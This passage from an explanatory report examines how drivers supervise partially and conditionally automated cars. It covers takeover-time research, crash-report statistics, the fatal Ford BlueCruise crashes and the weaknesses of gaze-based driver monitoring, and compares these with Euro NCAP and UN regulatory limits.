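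The sample was also too small to rule out rare misses. The drivers met 8,729 tricky situations in about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, or one every 13 miles or so. If they missed one in 2,900 on average, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no misses in a sample this size. At that rate, a driver would miss one about every 37,000 miles, which is only a few years of motorway driving for many people.

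The MIT results are compatible with the glance studies. A driver who checks her phone on an empty road and looks up before a junction will do well in an analysis of tricky situations, even though she often looks away. Dividing her attention this way is sensible if she can tell in advance where she will need to intervene, but it does not protect her from a silent failure on a road that looks easy.

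A much larger set of recordings also cannot show how often drivers should have stepped in but did not, because it contains only takeovers. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and closely reviewed 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of cases, so drivers do step in on their own initiative. But many of the recordings came from volunteers using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, who are probably more interested in the technology than most owners are.

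### What drivers believe the car will do

A driver who is watching the road may still act too late if she expects the car to deal with a problem. *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers*, a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article, describes confidential research that Ford did while developing BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system.

In 2018, Ford asked more than 40 people to drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' rival system, in Michigan. If the automatic steering failed and the car left its lane, the driver was responsible for steering it back, but one in four wrongly believed the car would do so. When a green light flashed as a signal to take the wheel, 80 per cent of drivers failed to notice it, although they noticed later warnings. Some drivers worried that such a system would make them complacent or lazy.

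A year later, Ford tested its own system in California, and 60 per cent of drivers made the same mistake about who had to bring the car back into its lane. More than half did not press the right button for adaptive cruise control. When Ford simulated an event that required them to take over, 10 per cent did not respond to the first warnings.

Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it had improved the graphics and messages before the 2021 launch, that nearly all drivers in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after a single drive, and that its research since the launch had found no sign of confusion. General Motors said that the 2018 results did not reflect its current system. These are reasonable objections to applying the old percentages to today's cars. But a driver who gives the right answer after one drive may not remember it after a year in which the car has almost always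 stayed in its lane.

Many drivers also know that they watch the road less when using partial automation. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, an online survey, 79 per cent of respondents said they always watched the road when driving manually, and 62 per cent said they always did with partial automation. People may be reluctant to admit inattention, so the true figures could be lower.

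### Can a less attentive driver be as safe?

Drivers of partially automated cars can be less attentive and still crash less often, because a hazard causes a crash only if the car and the driver both miss it. Suppose drivers are five times as likely to miss a hazard with automation as when driving by hand. If the car misses one hazard in ten, there will be half as many crashes as with manual driving (5 × 0.1 = 0.5). If it misses one in three, there will be about two-thirds more (5 × 1/3 ≈ 1.67).

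This calculation assumes that the car and the driver fail independently, but some hazards, such as an unlit car stopped on a dark motorway, are hard for both to detect. It also leaves out dangers that the automation creates, for example by steering out of the lane. Many cars without Level 2 already have automatic emergency braking, so some of the benefit is available without giving the driver less to do. The NTSB considers it uncertain whether adding automatic steering makes these cars safer.

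### Why Tesla's 2,439 crash reports cannot rank the systems

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has collected reports of Level 2 crashes since July 2021. A carmaker must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian.

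By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total, according to the NTSB. The next highest carmaker had filed 99, Ford had filed 35, and nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten each.

Much of this difference comes from how companies learn about crashes. Teslas automatically send data to Tesla, and 83 per cent of the company's reports came from this source. Ford's cars also send data, but not whether an airbag deployed. Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes in early 2024 nearly two weeks afterwards, from an online forum, and of the other about a month afterwards, when the NTSB asked about it.

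Based on the NTSB's percentages, excluding the reports that came from automatic data would leave roughly 415 for Tesla and 325 for the other carmakers together. Tesla's share would fall from 85 per cent to a little over half. The remaining gap could be because Tesla's drivers use Level 2 more, or because they crash more often when they use it. The reports cannot be used to separate these explanations because they do not include the miles that each company's customers drove with the system on.

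Carmakers that report few crashes may be undercounting them. A study of 2023 models from nine large carmakers, not including Tesla, found that 54 per cent had the equipment for Level 2 driving. Given how many of these cars were on the road, the NTSB concluded that companies were probably missing crashes, and it asked NHTSA to require that cars automatically notify their manufacturer of a crash.

Some crashes can also be hard to classify. In May 2025, a Ford pickup hit a guardrail on an exit ramp in Ohio and rolled over. The driver blamed the automation, and his wife, a Ford engineer, told the company that BlueCruise would not switch off. Ford later said the truck's data showed that he had pressed the accelerator fully and that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control had been active in the 20 seconds before the crash, according to The Wall Street Journal. A crash like this could still count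 under the 30-second rule. The limit is deliberately long because a shorter one could exclude crashes in which the driver took over just before impact.

The reports are more useful for learning how systems fail than how often they fail. In 2025, NHTSA said that the Fords' trouble with stationary vehicles at night seemed to have contributed to several near misses, as well as the collisions it was investigating. Such a pattern can reveal a defect even if nobody knows the overall crash rate.

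### Can carmakers show that their systems are safer per mile?

According to figures Tesla has published for years, its cars travel much further between crashes on Autopilot than the average American car does. This comparison has to account for where people use the system. Suppose a driver has one crash per million miles on motorways and three per million in town, and drives the same distance on each, so she averages two per million. If she uses Level 2 only on motorways, it will seem to halve her crash rate even if it has no effect on safety.

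Other differences can mislead as well.

| Difference | How it can distort the comparison |
|---|---|
| Driver | People who buy new, expensive cars may crash less often than average anyway |
| Age of the car | Newer cars have better brakes, lights and automatic emergency braking |
| Conditions | Drivers switch automation off in bad weather and heavy traffic, so manual driving includes more of the difficult miles |
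| Definition of a crash | A count of airbag deployments will be lower than a count that includes minor collisions |

Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention, but the main question is whether they do. Ford also said that the system had covered more than half a billion miles. Its reports to NHTSA included three fatal crashes by the end of 2025, or about 0.6 per 100 million miles. That is lower than the national figure of one death per 100 million miles, but the two aren't directly comparable, because motorways are safer than other roads and a fatal crash can kill more than one person. With only three crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8 per 100 million miles.

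Drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise, according to Dnistran in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. More miles will make the estimate of its crash rate more precise, but only if Ford learns about all the crashes.

A better method is to compare similar cars with and without Level 2 and count all their crashes on all roads. The NTSB describes a 2024 IIHS study that did this for Nissans from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The cars without Level 2 still had crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, IIHS found that the Level 2 cars did not crash less often, and concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. IIHS says an earlier analysis of insurance claims also found no safety benefit from adding lane centring.

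These results are evidence against the claim that Level 2 makes driving much safer overall, but they are weaker evidence about the risk while the system is on. The Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for 23 per cent of their motorway time, and motorways carry about a third of the miles that Americans drive. If other drivers use Level 2 as often, it is on for about 8 per cent of their miles. Even if crashes were equally common on every road, a system that halved the risk while it was on would reduce a car's total crashes by only 4 per cent, and one that doubled the risk would increase them by 8 per cent. A comparison of all crashes could easily miss either effect.

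## How long does a driver need to take back control?

A car at 75 mph covers about 33.5 metres every second. If its driver needs 3 seconds to take over, it travels about 100 metres before she does anything, or 335 metres if she needs 10 seconds. Experiments have measured takeover times from under 3 seconds to much longer than 10. The times vary partly because drivers react faster when they have to.

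### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading on her phone in a Level 3 car when the car sounds a takeover request. She has to notice the sound, look up, grasp what the traffic is doing (the situation awareness that the Air France pilots lost), and decide whether to brake, steer or stay in her lane. She also has to put the phone down and get her hands and feet back to the controls before she can act. After that, it may take her a while to steer steadily.

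Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. The time budget is the time from the request until the car reaches an obstacle or some other limit. A driver can take over within the time budget and still crash, because takeover time doesn't include the rest of the maneuver.

For example, many experiments issue the request 7 seconds before the car would hit something. At 75 mph, the obstacle is then about 235 metres away. If the driver brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, she needs

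33.5²/(2 × 7) ≈ 80 metres

to stop. She must therefore start braking within the first 155 metres, which gives her 4.6 seconds instead of 7. She may have longer if the next lane is clear and she can steer around the obstacle, but she has to check that first.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest summary of this research, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 75 mph travels 91 metres.

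Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which shows more clearly what causes a delay.

| Comparison | Average difference in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, instead of less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
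| Second takeover, instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request with sound, instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is better established. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent. Drivers can take longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and understand the request.

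Drivers take back control more slowly when they are given more time, because many use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore reflects how urgent the experiments were as well as how quickly drivers can take over. More than half of the group averages came from situations that Zhang and colleagues classed as highly urgent.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, considered unhurried takeovers, such as leaving a motorway at a planned exit, more common than urgent ones. They asked 26 people in a simulator to read a newspaper or monitor the car, and to take over when prompted. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds. People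 who had been reading took longer on average, and their times varied more.

Nobody in that experiment was about to crash, so the slowest driver might have reacted sooner in an emergency. But a carmaker that set its warning time from emergency experiments would rush drivers unnecessarily. Eriksson warned that a lead time of about 7 seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly, which endangers other people on a road that had been safe.

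### The slow drivers that an average hides

Takeover times are skewed, because nobody can react instantly but some people take many times longer than average. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, which are typical of these experiments. The average driver in the 7-second example then has almost 2 seconds to spare, but about 8 per cent of drivers take longer than 4.6 seconds and cannot stop in time.

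If the request to take over came 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers would have 7.6 seconds to start braking, and about 0.6 per cent would brake too late. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because some drivers would respond more slowly if they had more time. The estimate also relies on a smooth curve of response times, which doesn't account for drivers who have fallen asleep.

Zhang and colleagues point out that many published averages of takeover time leave out participants who never responded. They say their analysis cannot be used to estimate the risk of a crash or set a safe warning time, since accidents may come from extremely rare delays.

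Nearly all of the studies used simulators, where a slow reaction cannot hurt anybody. Most also tested each person several times, and practice makes people faster. A driver who has not had to take over in months has not had that practice.

Takeover times in real cars have been shorter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded. The drivers were probably mostly test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone who is reading could take over.

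The studies in the review recommend 5 to 15 seconds of warning. Their recommendations differ partly because the studies have different aims, such as avoiding a collision or keeping the driver comfortable. In the examples the review lists, the recommended warning was on average 6 seconds longer than the takeover itself. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. They think a warning can also come too early, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss it as a false alarm.

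An adaptive warning is sensible for planned handovers, such as at a motorway exit, where the car can alert the driver miles in advance. It helps less with a sudden problem, because the car cannot give a slow driver 15 seconds' notice of something it detects only 5 seconds away.

### Why a quick reaction can lead to poor control

Some of the first steps are close to reflexes. A driver can grab the wheel within a second or two of an alarm, before she knows whether there is a car beside her. Short takeover times also tend to occur in the most urgent situations, so they can be a sign of danger. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded fast but braked hard or steered sharply.

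In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the early steps of a takeover from the later ones. They had 57 people take over in nine simulated scenarios, which combined three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory game. Each time, the car beeped 7 seconds before it would have reached a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid it. The analysis covered 466 takeovers.

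The researchers then tested two possible predictors of each driver's performance. The first was situation awareness, measured with questionnaires and eye tracking. The second was spare capacity, which is how capable the driver felt minus how demanding she found the task, supplemented by measures of where she looked.

Drivers with greater situation awareness reacted sooner. Adding situation awareness to basic facts about the driver reduced the error in predicting how soon they looked at the road by about 10 per cent, while adding spare capacity made no significant difference. Drivers with more spare capacity drove more smoothly. Adding spare capacity reduced the error in predicting how hard they steered, accelerated and braked by 10 to 14 per cent, while adding situation awareness did not help significantly.

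The evidence on spare capacity is weaker than it looks because drivers rated themselves after each takeover. A driver who has just braked violently may well report that the task was hard. The experiment is still a good reason to measure the early and late steps separately, since a driver who is quick at one may be poor at the other.

The hazard matters too. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad et al., 2026) compared simulated takeovers in which drivers encountered either a pedestrian or a crash scene. Drivers' manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian, and the type of hazard affected their control of the car more than a conversation or a memory task did. A pedestrian may stop, speed up or turn back, so the driver has more to work out.

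Steering takes much longer to settle than any of these takeover times. Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. Their steering was better when automation switched off at regular, predictable intervals than when it switched off because they had been looking away. At 75 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in 35 seconds. Drivers can steer unsteadily without losing control, and on a straight, empty road this may not matter. But a driver who has to swerve 5 seconds after taking over is still steering worse than usual.

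### When no request starts the clock

In a silent failure, the system issues no takeover request, so researchers cannot measure takeover time in the usual sense. They can only measure how long the driver takes to respond after the hazard becomes visible, or how close she comes to hitting it.

Earlier experiments suggest that automation puts drivers at a disadvantage when they have to take back control. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which drivers braked later when the automation failed without alerting them than they did when driving manually. In another, the automatic steering failed without an alert, and drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

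Wang and colleagues tested whether the car could help by showing what it perceives. If a pedestrian is about to cross and the car has not marked her on the display, an observant driver can tell that the car may not stop. In the study, which appeared in April 2026, 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 sat in a moving simulator and supervised a Level 2 car in a town. Half drove by day and half at night. Each driver had one of four displays, projected onto the view ahead:

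- no extra information
- coloured boxes around the people, vehicles and signs that the car had detected
- a green line showing where the car planned to go in the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance
- both the boxes and the line

Every driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle. Three were in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. The other three were hidden at first: traffic behind trees at a junction, a pedestrian behind an advertising board, and another behind a parked car. Each hazard, or a clue to it such as the parked car, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. When the car failed, no alarm sounded, but the display omitted a box, drew the planned path through the hazard, or did both.

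Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 reported events (85 per cent) and did nothing in the other 32. But 48 drivers with six hazards each should have produced 288 events. Depending on what happened in the missing 70, the true takeover rate could be from 65 to 89 per cent.

Many of the takeovers were late. On average, drivers took over with about 1.1 seconds left before the collision. At 30 mph, a car covers 15 metres in that time and needs about 13 to stop under hard braking, so the average takeover would barely have been soon enough. The experiment did not test this, because the simulator paused as soon as the driver braked or steered and counted that as a success.

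Drivers took over less often at night, and about 0.6 seconds later. They responded about a second earlier to hazards in plain view than to hidden ones.

The displays had no significant direct effect on whether people took over. They showed a benefit only in an analysis of indirect effects, where all three displays were linked to higher situation awareness, and higher awareness was linked to more takeovers. The boxes alone raised awareness the most. Adding the green line reduced that gain, possibly because it cluttered the view.

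This indirect result is promising but doesn't prove that the displays prevent collisions. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure. Only 12 people used each display, and Wang and colleagues calculated that the study had a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

The drivers had also practised with one silent failure and then met six more in a single session, so they had good reason to be suspicious. An owner whose car has marked every pedestrian correctly for a year would be less likely to notice a missing box. The displays with the green line increased trust in the car by 16 points without the boxes and 21 with them, on a scale where the average was 46. More trust is not obviously good when the car has missed a pedestrian and planned a path through them, though it may please customers.

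### What Level 3 rules require

The rules for Level 3 cannot depend on the driver noticing a failure. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver looks away. It originally limited them to 60 km/h (37 mph), but since 2023 an amendment has allowed up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

When the car approaches a situation it cannot handle, it must issue a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. It keeps driving in the meantime, and must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins an automatic stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The stop cannot begin until 10 seconds after the first warning, unless the car has a severe fault.

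At 60 km/h, a car that waits 10 seconds after the first warning and then brakes at this rate travels about 200 metres before it stops. At 130 km/h, it travels more than 500 metres in 19 seconds. A driver who needed 25.7 seconds to take back control, like the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, would do so only after the car had stopped.

In most takeover experiments, the car hits something if the driver does nothing. But the UN regulation requires the car to brake or steer by itself if a collision is imminent, even during a transition demand. If the driver responds too slowly, the car should therefore stop rather than crash, though stopping on a fast road is also dangerous.

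This protection works only if the car detects the problem, and when it doesn't, the driver may quite legally be watching a film.

### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

Few people have been able to buy a Level 3 car. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany in 2022 and later in parts of the United States, and BMW followed in Germany in 2024. Both German companies have since been scaling back their Level 3 offerings.

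Other companies are still moving towards Level 3. In December 2025, China approved two models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for trials on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing. General Motors plans to introduce in 2028 a system that lets drivers look away from the road.

Google decided against relying on handovers after it filmed employees testing a motorway driving system in 2013. Some were putting on make-up or even asleep. Its self-driving project, now Waymo, turned to cars that need no driver.

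The main argument for skipping Level 3 is that a Level 3 car needs almost all the capabilities of a driverless one. To give 10 seconds' notice of a blocked lane at 130 km/h, a car has to identify the blockage from 360 metres away. If it cannot detect the blockage from that far, it has to handle it without the driver. It also has to detect its own failures, because a driver who is reading will not notice them. A car that can do all this and then stop safely hardly needs a human backup.

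Supporters can reply that Level 3 makes more realistic demands on human attention than Level 2. A Level 2 driver has to watch constantly, and evidence from Tesla and Volvo drivers suggests that many don't. A Level 3 driver has to respond to an alarm, which people do much better, and the car will stop if she doesn't. Liability also gives the manufacturer a reason to be careful about where the system can be used.

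Both arguments are reasonable, and which is stronger depends largely on speed. In a traffic jam, the car's sensors need to cover only a short distance ahead, and stopping in its lane is fairly safe. The driver is useful mainly for getting the car moving again. At 130 km/h, a car whose driver does not respond should be able to reach the hard shoulder by itself. A manufacturer whose car can do that reliably has solved much of the problem of Level 4 driving on motorways.

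## Can driver monitoring or shared steering keep a driver ready?

A Level 2 driver may have to react to a hazard without a takeover request, so carmakers need a way to keep her watching the road. Most monitor the driver and warn her if she seems inattentive. Another approach is shared steering, in which the car helps steer but leaves part of the work to her.

A driver monitoring system, like the shutdown device on a petrol tank, can fail safely or dangerously. A needless warning annoys a driver who is already watching the road, but if the system registers an inattentive driver as attentive, nobody learns of the failure until something goes wrong. In both of the fatal Ford crashes of 2024, the system recorded the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

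### What the sensors can detect

The older method uses a sensor to measure torque, or how hard the driver is twisting the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a set time, the car warns her to put her hands on the wheel. In the hands-on mode of Ford's BlueCruise, the first warning comes after 15 seconds.

Torque on the steering wheel is weak evidence of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading her phone. A weight hung on the wheel can also imitate a hand, much as the stray pulses at Fort Totten imitated a track signal. In 2016, a Tesla driver died in Williston, Florida, on a trip in which Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes. The NTSB reports that the sensor detected torque for a total of 25 seconds in that time.

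Drivers who try to comply can also have trouble with the sensor. One Tesla user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to get the sensor to detect their hands on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

A camera gives more direct evidence. Ford's camera sits on top of the steering column and estimates the driver's head position and gaze direction. The software assigns her gaze to a zone, such as the central screen, a side window or the footwell, and counts her as attentive only when she is looking at the windscreen.

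Ford's camera system was not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford's separate drowsiness detector looks for irregular steering, so it works only when the driver steers by hand. Automatic steering therefore removes a sign of tiredness when the driver has less to keep her alert.

### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

BlueCruise alerted the driver after he had looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. If he ignored it, the alerts became more urgent and the car eventually braked. But a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

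The driver in San Antonio was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and the stationary Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. BlueCruise had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds.

In the last 5 seconds, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, or one second in total. Each glance at the road restarted the timer, and the software rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

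Such short glances are a poor way to spot a stopped car. At a distance, a driver recognises that a car is stationary mainly by how fast its image grows, and it takes time to see that growth. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which only 1 per cent of the road scenes contained a hazard. People who saw each scene briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time.

Under Ford's rule, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without triggering an alert. She would watch the road 4 per cent of the time, and at 75 mph her car would travel about 540 feet between glances.

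### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

The camera on the steering column faces the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. A driver looking at a phone held there is also looking in almost the same direction as the road.

An image from two seconds before the Philadelphia crash shows the driver sitting upright with her eyes open and her hand around a dark rectangular object. The software recorded with high confidence that she was looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds.

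Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E. When their test driver looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, the software consistently registered him as looking through the windscreen. It correctly registered his gaze when he looked at markers just below the windscreen, so it could distinguish small differences in gaze but could not detect a phone in the way. The NTSB never obtained the driver's phone and describes her use of it only as likely.

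She was also drunk. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. A system that checks only where a driver is looking cannot detect such impairment.

She was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, which left her less time to react. At that speed, the road's shape allowed her a clear view of the stopped cars for about 5 seconds, compared with nearly 8 at the limit. The car that swerved around them may have blocked her view for part of that time. A better phone detector might have made her look up, but she would still have been drunk and speeding.

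Alcohol is involved in about 30 per cent of US road deaths. Congress told NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring technology to prevent impaired driving in all new cars, but NHTSA missed the deadline. It planned to finish analysing public comments by November 2026 and gave no date for a final rule.

### Why the cars did not brake

Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. (Jacobs gives the limit as 62 mph in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*.) Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, which sensors can mistake for stopped cars at long range. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit.

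Automatic emergency braking was still on, but it required a confidence of 5 out of 5 from the combined radar and camera data. In Philadelphia, the system first registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at such speeds.

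But hands-free BlueCruise could run at up to 80 mph. At night, between 65 and 80 mph, the driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard against hitting a stopped car, and only the monitor checked whether the driver was paying attention. Darkness also impairs both drivers and sensors.

Ford's cars had a feature that adjusted the cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers could leave it off while using BlueCruise. They could also set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, so it could have permitted 65 mph in the Philadelphia work zone.

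From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to begin braking automatically at up to 90 mph. Above 62 mph, it does not specify how much the car must slow down. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. By one estimate, this lower impact speed would reduce the chance of a serious or fatal injury from 76 per cent to under 1 per cent.

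### Ford's reply

Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). It also pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol (CBT News). Ford had previously told NHTSA that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse (Jacobs).

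Ford is right that nothing broke and that both drivers neglected their duty to watch the road. But inattention and misuse cannot fully excuse the monitor, because it exists to counter them. The specification is at fault if the monitor works as designed and still rates a driver attentive when he has watched the road for one second in five.

The NTSB considered Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone, and approved of limiting hands-free driving to mapped motorways. But it found that even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

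The NTSB recommended that Ford design new vehicles to count repeated short glances, recognise phones in the driver's line of sight, and keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is running. The NTSB cannot enforce this recommendation. NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened a defect investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis.

### Stricter limits in Europe

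Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has stricter criteria for driver monitoring. The criteria are voluntary, but a car needs an eye-tracking monitor to earn the top rating.

| | Ford Mach-E (2022) | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
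| Glance at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the wheel | Can register as watching the road | The monitor must detect it |

In San Antonio, the 3-second limit would have alerted the driver at least 2 seconds earlier during each of his long looks away. The 10-second limit might not have triggered another alert before the crash. He looked away for 5 or 8 seconds before the last alert and for 4 of the final 5 seconds, a total of 9 or 12. There is no detailed record of the 3 seconds in between. If he watched the road for 2 of them, the count would have restarted and would not have reached 10 before he crashed.

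A determined driver could still get around these limits. Suppose she keeps each look away just under 3 seconds, glances at the road for 0.2 seconds between looks, and watches the road for 2 seconds whenever her total time looking away approaches 10. If such short glances interrupt the 3-second count, she can avoid every alert while watching the road about a fifth of the time. That is five times as much as under Ford's rule, but still far too little to count as attentive.

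Stricter limits also cause more false alarms, because a driver has to look away from the road ahead to check her mirrors and blind spots. A monitor that allowed longer looks at a mirror than at the central screen would cause fewer false alarms.

The European Union has required distraction warnings based on the driver's gaze in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The warnings must work in both manual driving and partial automation. The United States has no such requirement, though the NTSB asked for performance standards in 2020 and in March 2026 asked NHTSA to require effective monitors in all new Level 2 cars. China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025 that would require Level 2 cars to monitor the driver.

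Tesla recalled two million US cars in December 2023 to add safeguards to its driver-assistance software. In 2024, Tesla began to rely more on a cabin camera. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its most capable Level 2 system, no longer required drivers to nudge the wheel regularly as long as the camera detected that they were watching the road.

### Do alerts and lockouts work?

Alerts clearly make people respond. But the new Tesla drivers in the IIHS study became better at satisfying the car without becoming more attentive.

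The Ford crashes show the same limitation. Both drivers received an alert in the 30 seconds before they crashed and then looked forward, at least briefly, which was enough to stop the warnings. An alert can interrupt a distraction, but the driver can become distracted again moments later.

A lockout is a stronger measure that disables automatic steering for the rest of the trip after several warnings, so an inattentive driver loses something she values. One of the Tesla users interviewed described forgetting to nudge the wheel during a phone call or while listening to music, until the car beeped and ended the session.

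A lockout can respond only to distraction that the monitor detects. The San Antonio driver's two alerts within half a minute could have triggered a strict lockout, but looking at a phone would never count towards one if the camera system classified it as looking at the road. A lockout also gives all the steering to a driver who has just shown that she is distracted, or who may be falling asleep. The car should therefore check that she is steering before it turns off its own steering, and otherwise slow down and stop somewhere safe.

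These observations do not show how many crashes a monitor prevents. A carmaker could find out more by randomly assigning different alert limits and lockouts to similar cars, then comparing near misses and long glances away from the road over several months. Ford already collects gaze data from a randomly selected group of its cars, which means much of the equipment for such a trial exists.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

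Even a perfect eye tracker would miss some unready drivers. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 106 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car in three test-track experiments. After 30 minutes, a vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid because the automation did not.

Victor and colleagues told 76 drivers about the system's limitations and their duty to supervise it, and some also received reminders to pay attention. Still, 21 of them (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, but requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

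Every driver who crashed had high trust in the automation. They seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle, and they realised too late that it would not. Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement depends on understanding the need to act as well as looking at the threat.

The 28 per cent figure may not apply to ordinary roads. Drivers on a test track may assume that nothing there can hurt them, and hitting a bag is less alarming than hitting a car. Because the sample was 76 people, the true proportion under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 per cent. But the experiment shows that drivers can watch the road without being ready to act, and readiness is hard for any camera to measure.

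Suppose drivers are looking away in 10 per cent of emergencies and always fail when they are, and that 5 per cent of those who are looking wait too long for the car to act. Drivers then fail in 14.5 per cent of emergencies (1 − 0.9 × 0.95). A monitor that kept everybody's eyes on the road would reduce this to 5 per cent, but it would not stop drivers who are looking from waiting too long.

A takeover request seems to address this problem, but a Level 2 car cannot issue one for a hazard it has failed to recognise. In a related test-track experiment, the car prompted drivers to take over shortly before the hazard came into view, and all of them did so without crashing.

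### Giving the driver part of the steering

Many lane-centring systems steer precisely and yield only to a fairly firm pull on the wheel. Shared steering yields more easily, so the driver can make small corrections without switching the system off. It also follows the lane less exactly, and the driver can feel this, which discourages her from leaving the steering to the car. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura in which shared steering made lane-keeping less precise but kept drivers more engaged.

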